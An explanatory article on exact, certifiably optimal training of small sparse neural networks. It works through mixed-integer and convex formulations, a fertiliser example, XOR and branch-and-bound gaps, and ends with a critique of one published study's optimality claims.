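# What globally optimal sparse neural networks guarantee beyond training error

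## Training error, error on new data, and what exact training promises

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, and training is the search for weights that make the function fit a set of examples. Nearly all networks in use are trained by gradient descent, which improves the weights a little at a time and gives no proof of how good the result is. Exact training uses a solver, a program that searches all networks of a stated kind and can prove that none fits the examples better than the one it returns, or better by more than a stated margin. So far this works only for small networks and small data sets. Its supporters hope that a network found this way, especially a sparse one with few nonzero weights, will also predict well on new cases and be easier to understand and trust.

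### A network small enough to check by hand

The networks are feed-forward, meaning that numbers pass through a series of layers from input to output. Each layer consists of neurons. A neuron multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds up the products and a constant (the bias), and applies an activation function to the sum. The most common activation function is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, according to *When Deep Learning Meets Polyhedral Theory* (Huchette, Muñoz and colleagues, 2023), a survey of the links between neural networks and linear optimisation. ReLU computes max(0, z), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The bend at zero makes multiple layers useful, because without a nonlinear activation function, a network with one input and one output can only compute a straight line, however many layers it has.

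Suppose a farm wants to predict the extra yield of a plot from the amount of fertiliser on it. Unknown to the farm, the first unit of fertiliser does nothing, the second raises the extra yield steadily from 0 to 1, and any more has no further effect. The farm has measured three plots, with 0.4, 1.2 and 1.8 units of fertiliser and extra yields of 0, 0.2 and 0.8. Its network has a single ReLU neuron and predicts max(0, wx + b) for an amount x, where w is the weight and b is the bias. With w = 1 and b = −1, the predictions match all three measurements exactly.

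A loss function measures how far a prediction is from the correct answer, here by the squared difference. The training error is the average loss on the examples the farm used to fit the network, and here it is zero. The population error is the expected loss on new examples from the same source. Over the range from 0 to 4 units, the network's predictions are correct up to 2 units and too high above that. At 3 units, for example, it predicts 2 when the true value is 1. If new plots are equally likely to get any amount in this range, the population error is 2/3. The training data could not have revealed this error because none of the three measured plots got more than 2 units.

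The population error is easy to compute here only because the example specifies how the data are generated. In practice people estimate it on a test set, a separate collection of examples not used in training. Comparing several versions of a network, say with different numbers of layers, requires a third collection, the validation set. Huchette and colleagues insist that the test set be used only to evaluate the one network chosen on the validation set. A network chosen by its test score is chosen partly for its luck on those examples, so the score overstates how well it will do on new data.

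### Gradient descent and exact training

Gradient descent computes how a small change in each weight and bias would change the training loss, then moves each one a short step in the direction that lowers the loss. The usual version, stochastic gradient descent, estimates these slopes from part of the data at each step. The method goes downhill from wherever it starts, and the loss of a neural network has valleys and plateaus at different heights. Huchette and colleagues note that it is therefore generally not guaranteed to reach a global optimum, a network with the lowest training loss in its class. They add that networks trained this way still tend to do well on new data.

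Gradient descent can get stuck when training the fertiliser network. Suppose training starts at w = −1 and b = 0. Every amount of fertiliser is positive, so the sum inside the neuron is negative for all three plots and the prediction is always zero. Small changes in w or b leave the prediction at zero, so all slopes are zero and gradient descent stops where it began. Training appears finished with an error of about 0.23, although a network in the same class has zero training error.

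*Training Under Challenge* (Yeganegi, Eamaz and Soltanalian, 2026) starts from the point that a flat training curve can accompany a global solution, a poor local one, a dead part of the network, or the limits of one optimiser and its settings. Finding a single better network proves that a result is not optimal, but proving that no better network exists is much harder because the argument has to cover every network in the class.

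*Non-convergence to global minimizers in data driven supervised deep learning* (Do, Hannibal and Jentzen, 2024) proves that gradient methods are very likely to miss the global optimum when they train large ReLU networks. For nine common methods, including plain stochastic gradient descent and Adam, the probability of not converging to a global optimum approaches one at least exponentially fast as the networks grow wider and deeper. The proof relies on neurons like the stuck one above. Random initialization leaves some neurons inactive, and their gradients are zero. The version of the theorem in the introduction assumes that even the best network leaves some training error, so it does not cover cases in which a network could fit the data perfectly. Do, Hannibal and Jentzen also stress that they have not shown training to fail. Gradient methods may well reach errors close to the optimum, and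 that would have to be the reason if they succeed.

Some local procedures have a proof of global convergence. Yeganegi and colleagues cite a proof by Akiyama (2025) for networks with activation functions whose slope is bounded away from zero everywhere. The proof doesn't cover ReLU, whose slope is zero for all negative inputs.

Exact training tackles the same minimisation problem as gradient descent. Given a class of networks, defined by the architecture, the weights allowed and any limits on size, the task is to find the network with the lowest average loss on the training examples, or the lowest value of some other objective. Unlike gradient descent, an exact solver returns both a network and a proven lower bound on the objective for every network in the class.

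Most of the work on exact training discussed here uses mixed-integer programs, which are optimisation problems where some variables must be whole numbers. These suit ReLU networks because each ReLU neuron is either on or off for a given training example, and a 0-1 variable can record which. The solver searches through the combinations of on/off settings, and it discards a whole group of them at once when it can prove that no network in that group beats the best one found so far.

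Training a ReLU network to global optimality is NP-hard even with a single hidden neuron, according to Huchette and colleagues, so no known method stays fast on all such problems as they grow. In *Optimal training of integer-valued neural networks with mixed integer programming*, Thorbjarnarson and Yorke-Smith (2020) count it as an advantage that mixed integer programming solvers need neither graphics processors nor much tuning of settings. They also concede that the solvers could not then handle "anything but small amounts of data", and they propose a way of training in batches to raise this limit.

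### Sparsity, and what "best" is relative to

A network is sparse if few of its weights, neurons or activations are nonzero. These are different properties. A zero weight removes one connection. A neuron whose incoming weights are all zero does not respond to the input, so it can be removed. Sparse activations mean that few neurons are active for a given example, which can happen even when every weight is nonzero.

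An exact solver can optimize sparsity and fit at the same time. In *Mathematical Programming Models for Exact and Interpretable Formulation of Neural Networks*, Ataei, Hasaj and colleagues (2025) do this by minimizing the sum of the squared error on the training data, penalties on the size of the weights, and a fixed penalty for every hidden layer kept. Their fully connected networks began with at most three hidden layers of ten neurons each, and the solver could switch off a layer if keeping it didn't reduce the other terms by more than its penalty.

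When the objective includes penalties, the optimal network may not be the one with the lowest training error. With a penalty of 0.1 times the absolute value of w in the fertiliser problem, the network that fits all three plots perfectly has an objective value of 0.1. A network with w = 0.8 and b = −0.7 misses two of the plots slightly, for a training error of 0.0024, but its penalty is only 0.08. Its objective value is therefore 0.0824, lower than that of the perfect fit.

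Changing the class or the data has a similar effect. If the farm had allowed only straight lines, the best of them would have a training error of about 0.015, and a solver could correctly certify that line as globally optimal. Now suppose the farm measures a fourth plot, with 3.5 units of fertiliser and an extra yield of 1. The original network predicts 2.5 there, so its training error rises from 0 to 0.56. A network that always predicts 0.5 has a lower training error, 0.17.

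A proof of optimality applies only to one class of networks, one objective and one data set. The certificates of Yeganegi and colleagues begin by specifying all three, along with details such as the network's numerical precision, because changing any of these changes the problem and possibly its optimum.

### What supporters hope for

The German Research Foundation (DFG) has funded a project on this subject, led by the mathematicians Marc Pfetsch in Darmstadt and Sebastian Pokutta in Berlin. The page of Pokutta's institute, ZIB's *Globally Optimal Neural Network Training*, says the project aims to compute globally optimal solutions "to improve generalization, robustness, and explainability". The entry in the funder's register, DFG's *Globally Optimal Neural Network Training*, more cautiously says the goal is to compute such solutions and "study their generalization, explainability, and robustness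 behavior". Researchers can study how optimal networks behave without expecting them to behave better, so the two descriptions don't establish how much improvement the researchers expected.

A third description of the project, in the project list of its priority programme, SPP 2298 *Theoretical Foundations of Deep Learning*, gives a different main motive, assessing how good the solutions from gradient descent are. For this, the optimal network serves as a benchmark and need not be one that anyone would want to use.

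There is some reason to hope for improvement. According to DFG, different training methods and starting points produce networks that behave very differently on new data, under disturbance and when people try to explain them. Gradient descent produces one of these networks more or less by accident, so it is natural to ask how the optimal ones behave. The project also planned to build sparsity into the optimisation itself, by minimising or limiting the number of nonzero quantities. Common practice instead removes small weights by rules of thumb and often leaves more weights than necessary. In SPP 2298, sparsity and symmetry are meant to support "generalizability and explainability". Optimality and sparsity are thus separate parts of the project's plan, and a benefit of the finished network could come from either.

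Ataei and colleagues make the strongest claims. They write that an optimal solution of their program offers guarantees "generally unavailable in heuristic deep learning pipelines", and they call the framework "a certifiable platform for trustworthy and transparent neural network design". Toro Icarte and colleagues claim less in *Training Binarized Neural Networks*. They use the solver to find weights that classify every training example correctly and, among those, the ones that score best on a proxy for performance on new data. More broadly, they see optimal solutions and proved bounds as useful for analysing how networks perform.

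### Five things a guarantee could cover

Words such as "certifiable" and "trustworthy" can refer to different facts about a network. A proof of optimality concerns one of these, the network's objective value on the training data. The fertiliser network trained on three plots with no penalty is optimal because squared errors cannot be negative and its average squared error is zero.

In this project, "generalisation" concerns population error. A guarantee about population error covers plots that nobody has measured, so it needs an assumption about where those plots come from. It is usually a generalisation bound, which is an upper limit on the population error that holds with a stated probability over the draw of the training data. A test set gives an estimate of the population error.

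One can also ask whether a network has some property for every input in a region. For example, in the network with w = 1 and b = −1, more fertiliser never lowers the predicted yield between 0 and 4 units, because the weight is positive. The claim that the predicted yield never exceeds 1 over that range is false, because the prediction at 3 units is higher. Both answers follow from the weights alone, without any knowledge of how the farm trained the network. Proving such a property is called verification, and the formal statement of the property is called the specification. Proving robustness in the German project's sense, meaning resistance to noise and to inputs altered to fool the network, is verification if the proof covers every permitted disturbance. Trying out some of the disturbances is only a test. Yeganegi and colleagues also distinguish robustness verification, which certifies properties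 of a network's predictions, from their own certificates, which concern how well one network minimises one fixed objective.

The network also runs within a larger system. On the farm, this might include a spreader with a flow sensor, software that rounds the numbers, and a driver who can override it. A theorem about max(0, x − 1) covers the sensor only if the theorem explicitly includes it. Yeganegi and colleagues require separate evidence for conclusions about deployment, such as calibration on the relevant population or an audit on data reserved for that purpose.

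Finally, DFG describes explainability as saliency, or how strongly each part of an input influences a prediction. Whether this information helps depends on the person who receives it. An agronomist who sees max(0, x − 1) written out will probably notice that it predicts ever larger harvests for ever more fertiliser. The formula for a network with thirty neurons in three layers is just as exact, but we would have to ask her to find out whether she would still notice this.

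## How training is written as an exact optimisation problem

A mixed-integer program consists of a list of unknowns, constraints on them and an objective to minimise. If the constraints and the objective only add up unknowns multiplied by known numbers, the problem is a mixed-integer linear program (MILP). When a network is trained this way, its weights are unknowns and constraints tie every prediction to them. The bend in the activation function is not linear, and neither is the multiplication of weights by activations from the second layer on. The bend is easy to encode, but the multiplication is harder, and the published formulations differ mainly in the compromise they use to handle it.

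### Encoding a ReLU neuron

In the fertiliser network, which predicts max(0, wx + b), the three measured amounts are known, while w and b are unknown. Each plot has its own sum inside the neuron: z₁ = 0.4w + b, z₂ = 1.2w + b and z₃ = 1.8w + b. Each plot also has its own activation, a₁, a₂ or a₃, because the same neuron can be on for one plot and off for another. All three plots share the same w and b. Patil and Mintz (2022), in *A Mixed-Integer Programming Approach to Training Dense Neural Networks*, call these separate activations and shared weights the backbone of their formulation.

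The sums are already linear in w and b. To get from a sum z to its activation a, the program adds a binary variable δ, which is 1 when the neuron is on, and two constants, z_min below zero and z_max above it, between which z must lie. Four inequalities then reproduce ReLU:

- a ≥ 0
- a ≥ z
- a ≤ z − z_min(1 − δ)
- a ≤ z_max δ

When δ = 1, the third inequality becomes a ≤ z. Combined with a ≥ z, this gives a = z, and since a ≥ 0, this setting is possible only when z ≥ 0. The fourth inequality becomes a ≤ z_max, which holds anyway. When δ = 0, the fourth inequality becomes a ≤ 0, so a = 0, and since a ≥ z, this setting is possible only when z ≤ 0. The third becomes 0 ≤ z − z_min, which also holds anyway. At z = 0, both settings are possible and both give a = 0.

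The two inequalities containing δ are big-M constraints, which a binary variable switches on or off using a large constant. Finding valid constants requires limits on the weights. If w and b must lie between −2 and 2, z₃ must lie between −5.6 and 5.6. The solver then finds the best network within the weight limits, but a better one may exist outside them. Larger constants would still be correct, but they make the problem harder to solve. The solver starts from an easier problem in which δ may be a fraction. At z = 0 and δ = 1/2, the true activation is 0, but the inequalities allow up to 2.8 with these constants and up to 28 with constants ten times as large.

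The objective is the average of a₁², (a₂ − 0.2)² and (a₃ − 0.8)². It is zero when w = 1, b = −1 and the three δs are 0, 1 and 1. The squares make this a quadratic program, which many of the same solvers accept. *ReLU activated Multilayer Neural Networks trained with Mixed Integer Linear Programs* (Goebbels, 2020) keeps the objective linear by minimising absolute errors. It writes each error as p − q, where p and q are nonnegative unknowns, and minimising p + q gives the absolute value of the error.

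Separate activations make the program large, because every hidden neuron needs one binary variable per training example. Toro Icarte and colleagues trained networks with up to two hidden layers of 16 neurons on at most 100 images of handwritten digits, so their largest programs have 3,200 binary variables for the hidden activations alone.

### Unknown weights times unknown activations

Suppose a second layer receives the activations of two hidden neurons. For training example i, its sum is v₁aᵢ₁ + v₂aᵢ₂ + c, where v₁ and v₂ are the weights and c is the bias. Both factors in each product are now unknown, so no linear equation can describe the product. For example, the pairs v = 2, a = 0.5 and v = 0.5, a = 2 both have the product 1. A linear equation that holds for both pairs must also hold halfway between them, at v = a = 1.25, but the product there is about 1.56 rather than 1.

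This is why training is harder to encode than analysing a trained network, whose weights are constants.

If one factor is binary, linear inequalities can describe the product exactly. A threshold neuron outputs h = 1 if its sum is at least zero and h = 0 otherwise. For a weight v between −V and V, a new unknown s equals the product vh under these constraints:

- −Vh ≤ s ≤ Vh
- v − V(1 − h) ≤ s ≤ v + V(1 − h)

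When h = 0, the first line makes s zero, which the second line allows. When h = 1, the second line makes s equal to v.

Another option is to make the weight discrete. A ternary weight (−1, 0 or 1) is the difference of two binary variables, and the same technique applies to the product of each binary variable and a continuous ReLU activation. Weights with a wider range of integer values need more binary variables.

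### What each formulation gives up

Kurtz and Bah (2021), in *Efficient and Robust Mixed-Integer Optimization Methods for Training Binarized Deep Neural Networks*, use threshold neurons instead of ReLU and allow real-valued weights. They prove that when every layer uses thresholds, limiting the weights to the range from −1 to 1 does not reduce the set of functions the network can represent, because dividing a neuron's weights and threshold by the same positive number leaves all its on/off decisions unchanged. The limit also allows small big-M constants. For example, 11 is enough for a neuron that receives ten binary activations.

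In *Optimal training of integer-valued neural networks with mixed integer programming*, Thorbjarnarson and Yorke-Smith restrict both factors. Weights are whole numbers from −P to P, and a neuron outputs −1 or +1 according to the sign of its weighted sum. The product is then either the weight or its negative, and four inequalities again enforce the correct value. Integer weights save memory on small devices, but they allow fewer networks, so the best of these may have a higher training error than the best network with real weights.

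They also offer three objectives, which can have different optimal networks. The first maximises the number of correct predictions, by any margin. The second approximates a squared penalty on every output that misses a margin of 1/2, and the third maximises the number of outputs that reach this margin. Toro Icarte and colleagues require a correct answer on every training example, so they assume that the data contain no wrong labels, since even one could leave the solver without a solution.

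A threshold neuron is off when its sum is strictly below zero, but solvers do not handle strict inequalities. Thorbjarnarson and Yorke-Smith therefore require the sum to be at most −0.0001, in line with their solver's numerical tolerance. This excludes valid networks in which a neuron's sum falls between −0.0001 and 0 on some training example.

Patil and Mintz encode training exactly for threshold neurons with bounded real weights, but only approximately for ReLU neurons. For ReLU, they replace each product with a McCormick relaxation, a set of linear inequalities that allows the true product but also other values. For example, if a weight lies between −1 and 1 and an activation between 0 and 1, then at weight 0 and activation 0.5 the inequalities allow any value from −0.5 to 0.5, although the true product is 0. The solver can therefore report a lower loss than its weights achieve. Splitting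 the weight's range in two halves the largest possible error but requires more binary variables. Patil and Mintz tested only the threshold version.

Even their threshold version replaces the negative log-likelihood, the usual classification loss, with a linear loss equal to the largest output minus the output for the correct class. With two classes, the two losses differ by at most log 2 (about 0.69) per example. Giving every class the same output would make the linear loss zero without classifying anything, so the program includes constraints that force the outputs to differ.

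Goebbels keeps both ReLU and real weights but does not guarantee a joint optimum across layers. With the inputs to a layer fixed, its weights are the only unknowns and the program is linear. With the weights fixed, another program adjusts the layer's inputs, which become the targets for the layer before. The method works backwards through the network and repeats. Each step has an optimal solution, but no step optimises all the layers together. Goebbels reports that the outcome depends strongly on the random starting weights. If the procedure always found the global optimum, the final training error would not depend on them.

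### XOR with two hidden neurons

XOR ("exclusive or") is a function of two binary inputs that is 1 when exactly one of them is 1. Minsky and Papert proved that a single layer cannot represent it, and Huchette and colleagues recall that this proof helped to end an early wave of interest in neural networks. To represent XOR, a single threshold neuron with weights w₁ and w₂ and bias b would need b < 0, w₁ + b ≥ 0, w₂ + b ≥ 0 and w₁ + w₂ + b < 0. Adding the two middle conditions gives w₁ + w₂ + b ≥ −b, which is positive, so the last condition fails.

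The next example is a network with two hidden threshold neurons and one threshold output, whose weights and biases are all whole numbers from −2 to 2. It has nine parameters, with four weights and two biases in the hidden layer and two weights and a bias at the output. The training set consists of all four input pairs, so the program has eight binary variables for the hidden neurons, four for the output, and eight more unknowns for the products of output weights and hidden activations.

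On these data every hidden sum z is a whole number between −6 and 6, so the condition z < 0 can be written as z ≤ −1 without excluding any network. The inequalities z ≥ −6(1 − h) and z ≤ −1 + 7h then make each hidden binary h equal 1 when z ≥ 0 and 0 when z < 0. The output binaries o₁ to o₄ have constraints of the same form. The correct answers are 0, 1, 1 and 0, so the number of errors is o₁ + (1 − o₂) + (1 − o₃) + o₄, which is linear.

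In one solution, hidden neuron h₁ is 1 if x₁ + x₂ − 1 ≥ 0 (at least one input is 1), and hidden neuron h₂ is 1 if x₁ + x₂ − 2 ≥ 0 (both inputs are 1). The output is 1 if h₁ − h₂ − 1 ≥ 0.

| Inputs | h₁ | h₂ | Sum at the output | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 | 0 |

The network makes no errors, so it is optimal. Another network is also optimal. It has one hidden neuron that is on only for the inputs 1, 0 and a second that is on only for 0, 1, and it outputs 1 if either neuron is on. If the objective only counts errors, both networks have the same objective value, and the solver could return either.

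### Formulas for sparsity

A sparsity penalty can break such ties. The program can penalise four quantities, shown here for weights and biases between −W and W.

| Quantity | New unknowns and constraints | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Nonzero weights | A binary r for each weight w, with −Wr ≤ w ≤ Wr | Sum of all r |
| Absolute weights (L1) | A number t for each weight w, with −t ≤ w ≤ t | Sum of all t |
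| Neurons | A binary k for each neuron, with −Wk ≤ w ≤ Wk for its bias and every weight into or out of it | Sum of all k |
| Activations | None, since the program already has the binaries δ or h | Their sum over all hidden neurons and training examples |

Minimising the penalty pushes r to zero for every zero weight and t down to the absolute value of w. Toro Icarte and colleagues minimise the number of nonzero weights among networks that fit every example. Their weights are ternary, so this count equals the L1 sum. Kurtz and Bah instead propose limiting the number of nonzero weights in a layer. The neuron switch comes from Thorbjarnarson and Yorke-Smith, and the layer penalty of Ataei and colleagues serves the same purpose for a whole layer.

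When weights can differ in size, minimising the number of nonzero weights and minimising the L1 norm can select different networks. Suppose the correct answer is x₁ + x₂, and in every training example a third input happens to equal (x₁ + x₂)/3. A network can put a weight of 1 on each of the first two inputs or a weight of 3 on the third. Minimising the number of nonzero weights selects the single weight of 3, while minimising the L1 norm selects the two weights of 1, because they sum to only 2. Both networks fit the training data perfectly, but they give different answers on any new case where the third input does not equal (x₁ + x₂)/3.

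An L1 penalty needs no extra binary variables, so it takes less computation, but it is a poor measure of sparsity for threshold neurons with real weights. Dividing a neuron's incoming weights and bias by 100 cuts its share of the penalty to a hundredth without removing a connection or changing a decision. Only the numerical tolerance limits how far the weights can shrink.

A neuron penalty counts neurons but not their connections, so it is lower for one neuron with ten inputs than for two neurons with one input each. The first three penalties are equal for the two XOR networks because each has two hidden neurons and six nonzero weights, all 1 or −1. Over the four training examples, hidden neurons are active four times in total in the network in the table and twice in the other, so the other has the lower activation penalty. This penalty covers only the training examples, and more neurons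 may be active on new inputs.

### Enumerating activation patterns

For a network with one hidden layer, listing every on/off pattern in advance also removes the need for binary variables. With three plots, the fertiliser neuron would have eight patterns, but only six can occur, because a straight line cannot be positive at the middle plot and negative at both others, or the reverse. Within each pattern, ReLU is linear. If the neuron is off for the first plot and on for the other two, the task is to minimise (1.2w + b − 0.2)² + (1.8w + b − 0.8)² subject to 0.4w + b ≤ 0, 1.2w + b ≥ 0 and 1.8w + b ≥ 0.

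This problem is convex, so every local minimum is global and standard solvers can find it. Here the minimum is zero. The lowest training error is about 0.017 if the neuron is on for all three plots, and about 0.013 if it is on only for the last. The best result over all six patterns is the global optimum.

Arora, Basu and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding Deep Neural Networks with Rectified Linear Units*, turned this idea into an algorithm for one hidden layer of any fixed width. Multiplying a ReLU neuron's incoming weights and bias by a positive number multiplies its output by the same number, so the size of each output weight can move into the hidden layer, leaving only a sign, +1 or −1. This avoids the product of unknowns, because the algorithm tries every combination of signs and patterns and solves a convex problem for each. It requires a single numerical output and a convex loss,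 such as the squared error.

Two ReLU neurons and the four XOR examples give four combinations of signs and 14 possible patterns per neuron, or 4 × 14² = 784 convex problems. For 16 neurons and 100 examples with two inputs each, the number of problems can exceed 10⁶⁸. The running time is polynomial in the number of examples only if the number of neurons and the number of inputs per example both stay fixed.

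The number of misclassified points is not a convex loss, so this method does not cover it. *Functional design of efficient and parallelizable combinatorial generators using convolution* (2025) describes an enumeration algorithm by He and colleagues that minimises this number for two-layer networks. The algorithm lists combinations of data points, where each combination fixes a dividing plane, and then lists combinations of those planes.

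### One convex program for the whole network

Arora's algorithm chooses a pattern for every neuron separately, so each added neuron multiplies the work. In *Neural Networks are Convex Regularizers*, Pilanci and Ergen (2020) include every pattern once in a single convex program. Their objective is the squared error plus weight decay, a penalty on the sum of the squared weights.

As before, multiplying a neuron's incoming weights by the size of its output weight gives a single vector v. Two neurons with the same pattern and output sign can merge, because adding their vectors leaves the pattern and the combined output unchanged, so one vector for each pattern and sign is enough. For a given v, the weight-decay penalty is smallest when the incoming weight vector and the output weight are equal in size, and it is then proportional to the length of v, ‖v‖.

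Let X be the table of inputs, with one row per example, and y the list of correct answers. For each pattern p, let D_p be the diagonal matrix with a 1 for every example where the neuron is on and a 0 elsewhere. The program minimises

½‖Σ D_p X(v_p − u_p) − y‖² + β Σ (‖v_p‖ + ‖u_p‖)

over all vectors v_p and u_p, subject to (2D_p − I)Xv_p ≥ 0 and (2D_p − I)Xu_p ≥ 0. The vectors v_p belong to neurons with a positive output weight and the vectors u_p to those with a negative one. The constraints keep each vector within its pattern, I is the identity matrix, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty tends to make whole vectors zero, which removes neurons, though it does not minimise their number.

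The convex program is exact for a two-layer ReLU network with weight decay if it includes every activation pattern and the network has at least as many neurons as an optimal solution of the program. For a narrower network, the convex optimum is only a lower bound on the best training objective. There is always an optimal solution with at most one more neuron than there are training examples. Unlike a mixed-integer program, the convex program generally cannot be used to find the best network with exactly two neurons.

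The number of patterns is the other limit. For n examples whose input table has rank r (the number of independent columns, counting a column of ones for the bias), Pilanci and Ergen give a bound of at most 2[C(n−1, 0) + … + C(n−1, r−1)] patterns, where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. The bound equals the actual count in both the fertiliser problem (six) and XOR (14). For 100 examples, it is 9,902 with two inputs and about 35 trillion with ten.

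Later work has extended the method and tried to shorten the list of patterns. *Implicit Convex Regularizers of CNN Architectures* (2020) covers two- and three-layer convolutional networks, which keep the rank low by applying the same small filters across an image. *A Recovery Guarantee for Sparse Neural Networks* (2025) points out that sparse weights greatly reduce the number of patterns, which helps make exact training possible. If each neuron may use only two of the ten inputs, there are 45 pairs with at most 9,902 patterns each, or fewer than 450,000 in all.

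Pilanci and Ergen also suggest drawing patterns at random as an approximation. *Convex Optimization for Alignment and Preference Learning on a Single GPU* (2026) relies on a result by Mishkin and colleagues that the smaller program built from these samples has the same optimal solution as the full one under mild conditions. If the sample misses a pattern that the best network uses, the smaller program can return a worse network. The full program has a companion problem, its dual, which gives a lower bound to check any network against, but the dual has constraints for every pattern and so requires the full list of patterns.

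A convex formulation is not necessarily fast to solve. *Towards Provable and Scalable Training of Quantized Neural Networks with Ising Optimization* (2025) gives an exact convex formulation for a wider range of activation functions. This formulation moves all the difficulty into one constraint, which requires a matrix of unknowns to belong to the completely positive cone. The paper does not claim that this makes exact training possible in polynomial time.

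## What a certificate of global optimality proves

A training problem written as a mixed-integer program still has to be solved. A network with 16 hidden neurons and 100 training examples has 1,600 on/off settings, which can combine in more than 10⁴⁸¹ ways. Solvers use branch and bound to rule out large groups of these combinations at once. How much the result proves depends on the gap between the objective value of the network found and the solver's lower bound on the optimal value.

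### Branch and bound on four plots

The fertiliser problem with its fourth plot, where 3.5 units gave an extra yield of 1, is small enough to follow by hand. The network predicts max(0, wx + b), and the objective is the average squared error. The neuron can be on or off for each plot, which gives 16 combinations. Suppose the solver's incumbent, the best solution it has found so far, is the network with w ≈ 0.33 and b ≈ −0.08. Its neuron is on for all four plots, and its error is 0.0258.

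The solver branches by splitting the combinations into two groups, with one binary variable fixed at 0 in the first and at 1 in the second. For each group it solves a relaxation, an easier problem that allows every network in the group and possibly other solutions. The relaxation's minimum therefore cannot be higher than the best value in the group. Here the relaxation ignores the errors on plots whose setting is still open. Real solvers usually let the open binary variables take fractional values instead, which gives bounds at least as tight.

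| Setting of the neuron | Lower bound | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| Off at 3.5 units | 0.25 | Discard 8 combinations |
| On at 3.5, off at 1.8 | 0.16 | Discard 4 combinations |
| On at 3.5 and 1.8, off at 1.2 | 0.078 | Discard 2 combinations |
| On at 3.5, 1.8 and 1.2 | 0.0237 | Branch again |
| The same, and off at 0.4 | 0.0272 | Discard 1 combination |
| The same, and on at 0.4 | 0.0258 | Stop, since this equals the incumbent |

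If the neuron is off at 3.5 units, the network predicts 0 there instead of 1. That error alone adds 0.25 to the average, so all eight combinations with that setting are worse than the incumbent.

The lower bound for the whole problem is the lowest bound among the groups still open. After the third split it is 0.0237, so the optimality gap is (0.0258 − 0.0237) / 0.0258, or about 8%. The last split closes the gap. The incumbent was optimal from the start, and the splits served only to prove it. A solver that ran out of time at 8% would have returned the same network, but its output would not have shown whether a better one existed.

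Symmetry makes the proof longer. Swapping two hidden neurons, along with their weights, leaves the network's predictions unchanged, so a layer of ten neurons has 3,628,800 equivalent orderings. Without further constraints, the solver may have to rule out the same network in many different orderings. Ataei and colleagues require the sums of the neurons' incoming weights to be in descending order, which removes most of these copies without losing any function the network could compute.

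### What follows from a gap

A gap of zero proves that no network in the class has a lower objective value on the training data. Other networks may have the same value, as the two XOR networks do. If the solver stops at a tolerance of 1%, the best possible value may be up to 1% lower than the one it reports.

When the objective includes penalties, the training error may not be minimal even if the gap is zero. Suppose a network has a training loss of 2 and penalties of 8, for an objective value of 10, and the solver stops with a gap of 8.6%. The loss and penalties of any network in the class must then add up to at least 9.14, so a network with penalties of 8 or less must have a loss of at least 1.14. This minimum is 43% below the loss of the network found, much more than the 8.6% gap, because the gap is a share of the whole objective and the loss is only a fifth of it. A network with larger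 penalties could have an even lower loss, and once the penalties reach 9.14, the bound allows a loss of zero.

Closing the gap raises the bound to 10, so no network with penalties of 8 or less has a loss below 2, but one with penalties of 9 could have a loss of 1. To prove that the training loss itself is minimal, the solver would have to run again without the penalties. To find the lowest loss at a given level of sparsity, it would have to treat that level as a fixed limit.

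The choice of loss matters in the same way. If the correct answers are 0 and 1, outputs of 0.4 and 0.6 each have a squared error of 0.16, but rounding them gives the right class both times. A lower bound on the squared error is therefore not a lower bound on the number of misclassified examples.

Finding a better network gives a lower bound on a network's distance from the optimum. If a network has an objective value of 10 and another in the same class has a value of 9, the first is at least 1 above the optimum. Yeganegi and colleagues build a monitoring system on this inequality. It runs a fixed set of procedures that try to construct a better network and keeps any they find. If every procedure fails, an upper bound on the distance still requires a separate argument that the procedures cover every way the network could improve. Yeganegi and colleagues also prove that a ReLU network can converge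 to a point that is not globally optimal even with infinitely many exact optimisations of its last layer.

### Ataei and colleagues' results

Ataei and colleagues call the networks their program produces globally optimal. They tested fully connected networks, which could keep up to three hidden layers, on three small tables of measurements (Iris, Wine and Wisconsin Breast Cancer). For MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, they used a convolutional network, which slides small sets of weights called filters across the image. It had two convolutional layers with six filters each, a max-pooling layer (which keeps only the largest value in each small patch) and a fully connected hidden layer before the output.

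The objective was the sum of the squared errors, 0.09 times the absolute weights, 0.005 times the squared weights, and a penalty for each layer kept (each filter, in the convolutional network). The penalty was 0.01, 0.1 or 1, depending on the data set. The solver was Gurobi 12.0, a commercial program, and each run was set to stop at a gap of 1% or after two hours.

| Data | Units kept | Zero weights | Test accuracy | Final gap |
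|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iris | 2, 1 and 0 neurons | 80.5% and 41.2% | 96.7% | 8.6% |
| Breast cancer | 1, 0 and 0 neurons | 63.6% | 98.2% | 4.0% |
| Wine | 3, 1 and 0 neurons | 71.5% and 30.0% | 99.1% | 10.2% |
| MNIST | 4 of 6 filters, 7 hidden neurons | 62.5% (convolutional), 75.0% (dense) | 91.0% | 20.3% |

No reported gap is within the 1% tolerance, so the time limit must have ended the runs. Ataei and colleagues write that the gap for Iris "confirms that the solver approached near-global optimality". If the lower bound is valid, the best possible objective value is at most 8.6% lower than the one the solver found. For MNIST, it could be a fifth lower. These bounds give information about the networks that gradient descent doesn't supply, but they don't certify that any of the networks is optimal.

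The results also do not show how much of each objective value is loss and how much is penalties, so readers cannot turn the gaps into bounds on the training loss, as in the example with a loss of 2. The test accuracies come from data held back from training, with ten rotating test sets for each of the three tables and one fixed test set for MNIST. They would be equally good evidence about new data without the solver's lower bound.

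### Does the printed model describe the network?

A certificate of global optimality applies to the optimization program given to the solver. Ataei and colleagues print a model that differs in several ways from the network they describe.

They call the problem a mixed-integer linear program, but its objective has squared terms and its constraints multiply unknown weights by unknown activations. None of the printed constraints replace these products with linear expressions. Gurobi can handle products of unknowns by splitting the ranges of continuous variables as well as fixing binaries, so the runs are possible, but the problem is of a harder kind than the name suggests.

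A more serious problem is a constraint that requires the sum z inside every hidden neuron to satisfy 0 ≤ z on every training example. ReLU leaves nonnegative numbers unchanged, so each neuron simply outputs its sum on the training data. Stacking such layers gives an affine function, a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant, so the fully connected network cannot fit the training data better than linear regression. The fertiliser network with w = 1 and b = −1 would violate the constraint because its sum for the plot with 0.4 units is −0.6. Even with an extra output weight and bias, the lowest training error on the original three plots under this constraint would be that of the best straight line, about 0.015, while a ReLU network without the constraint can reach zero.

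This is unlikely to be a slip in a single line, because the text on convolutional networks also restricts the sums to the range from 0 to M and describes this as matching the behaviour of ReLU. Max pooling is still nonlinear in that network, so its predictions need not be affine.

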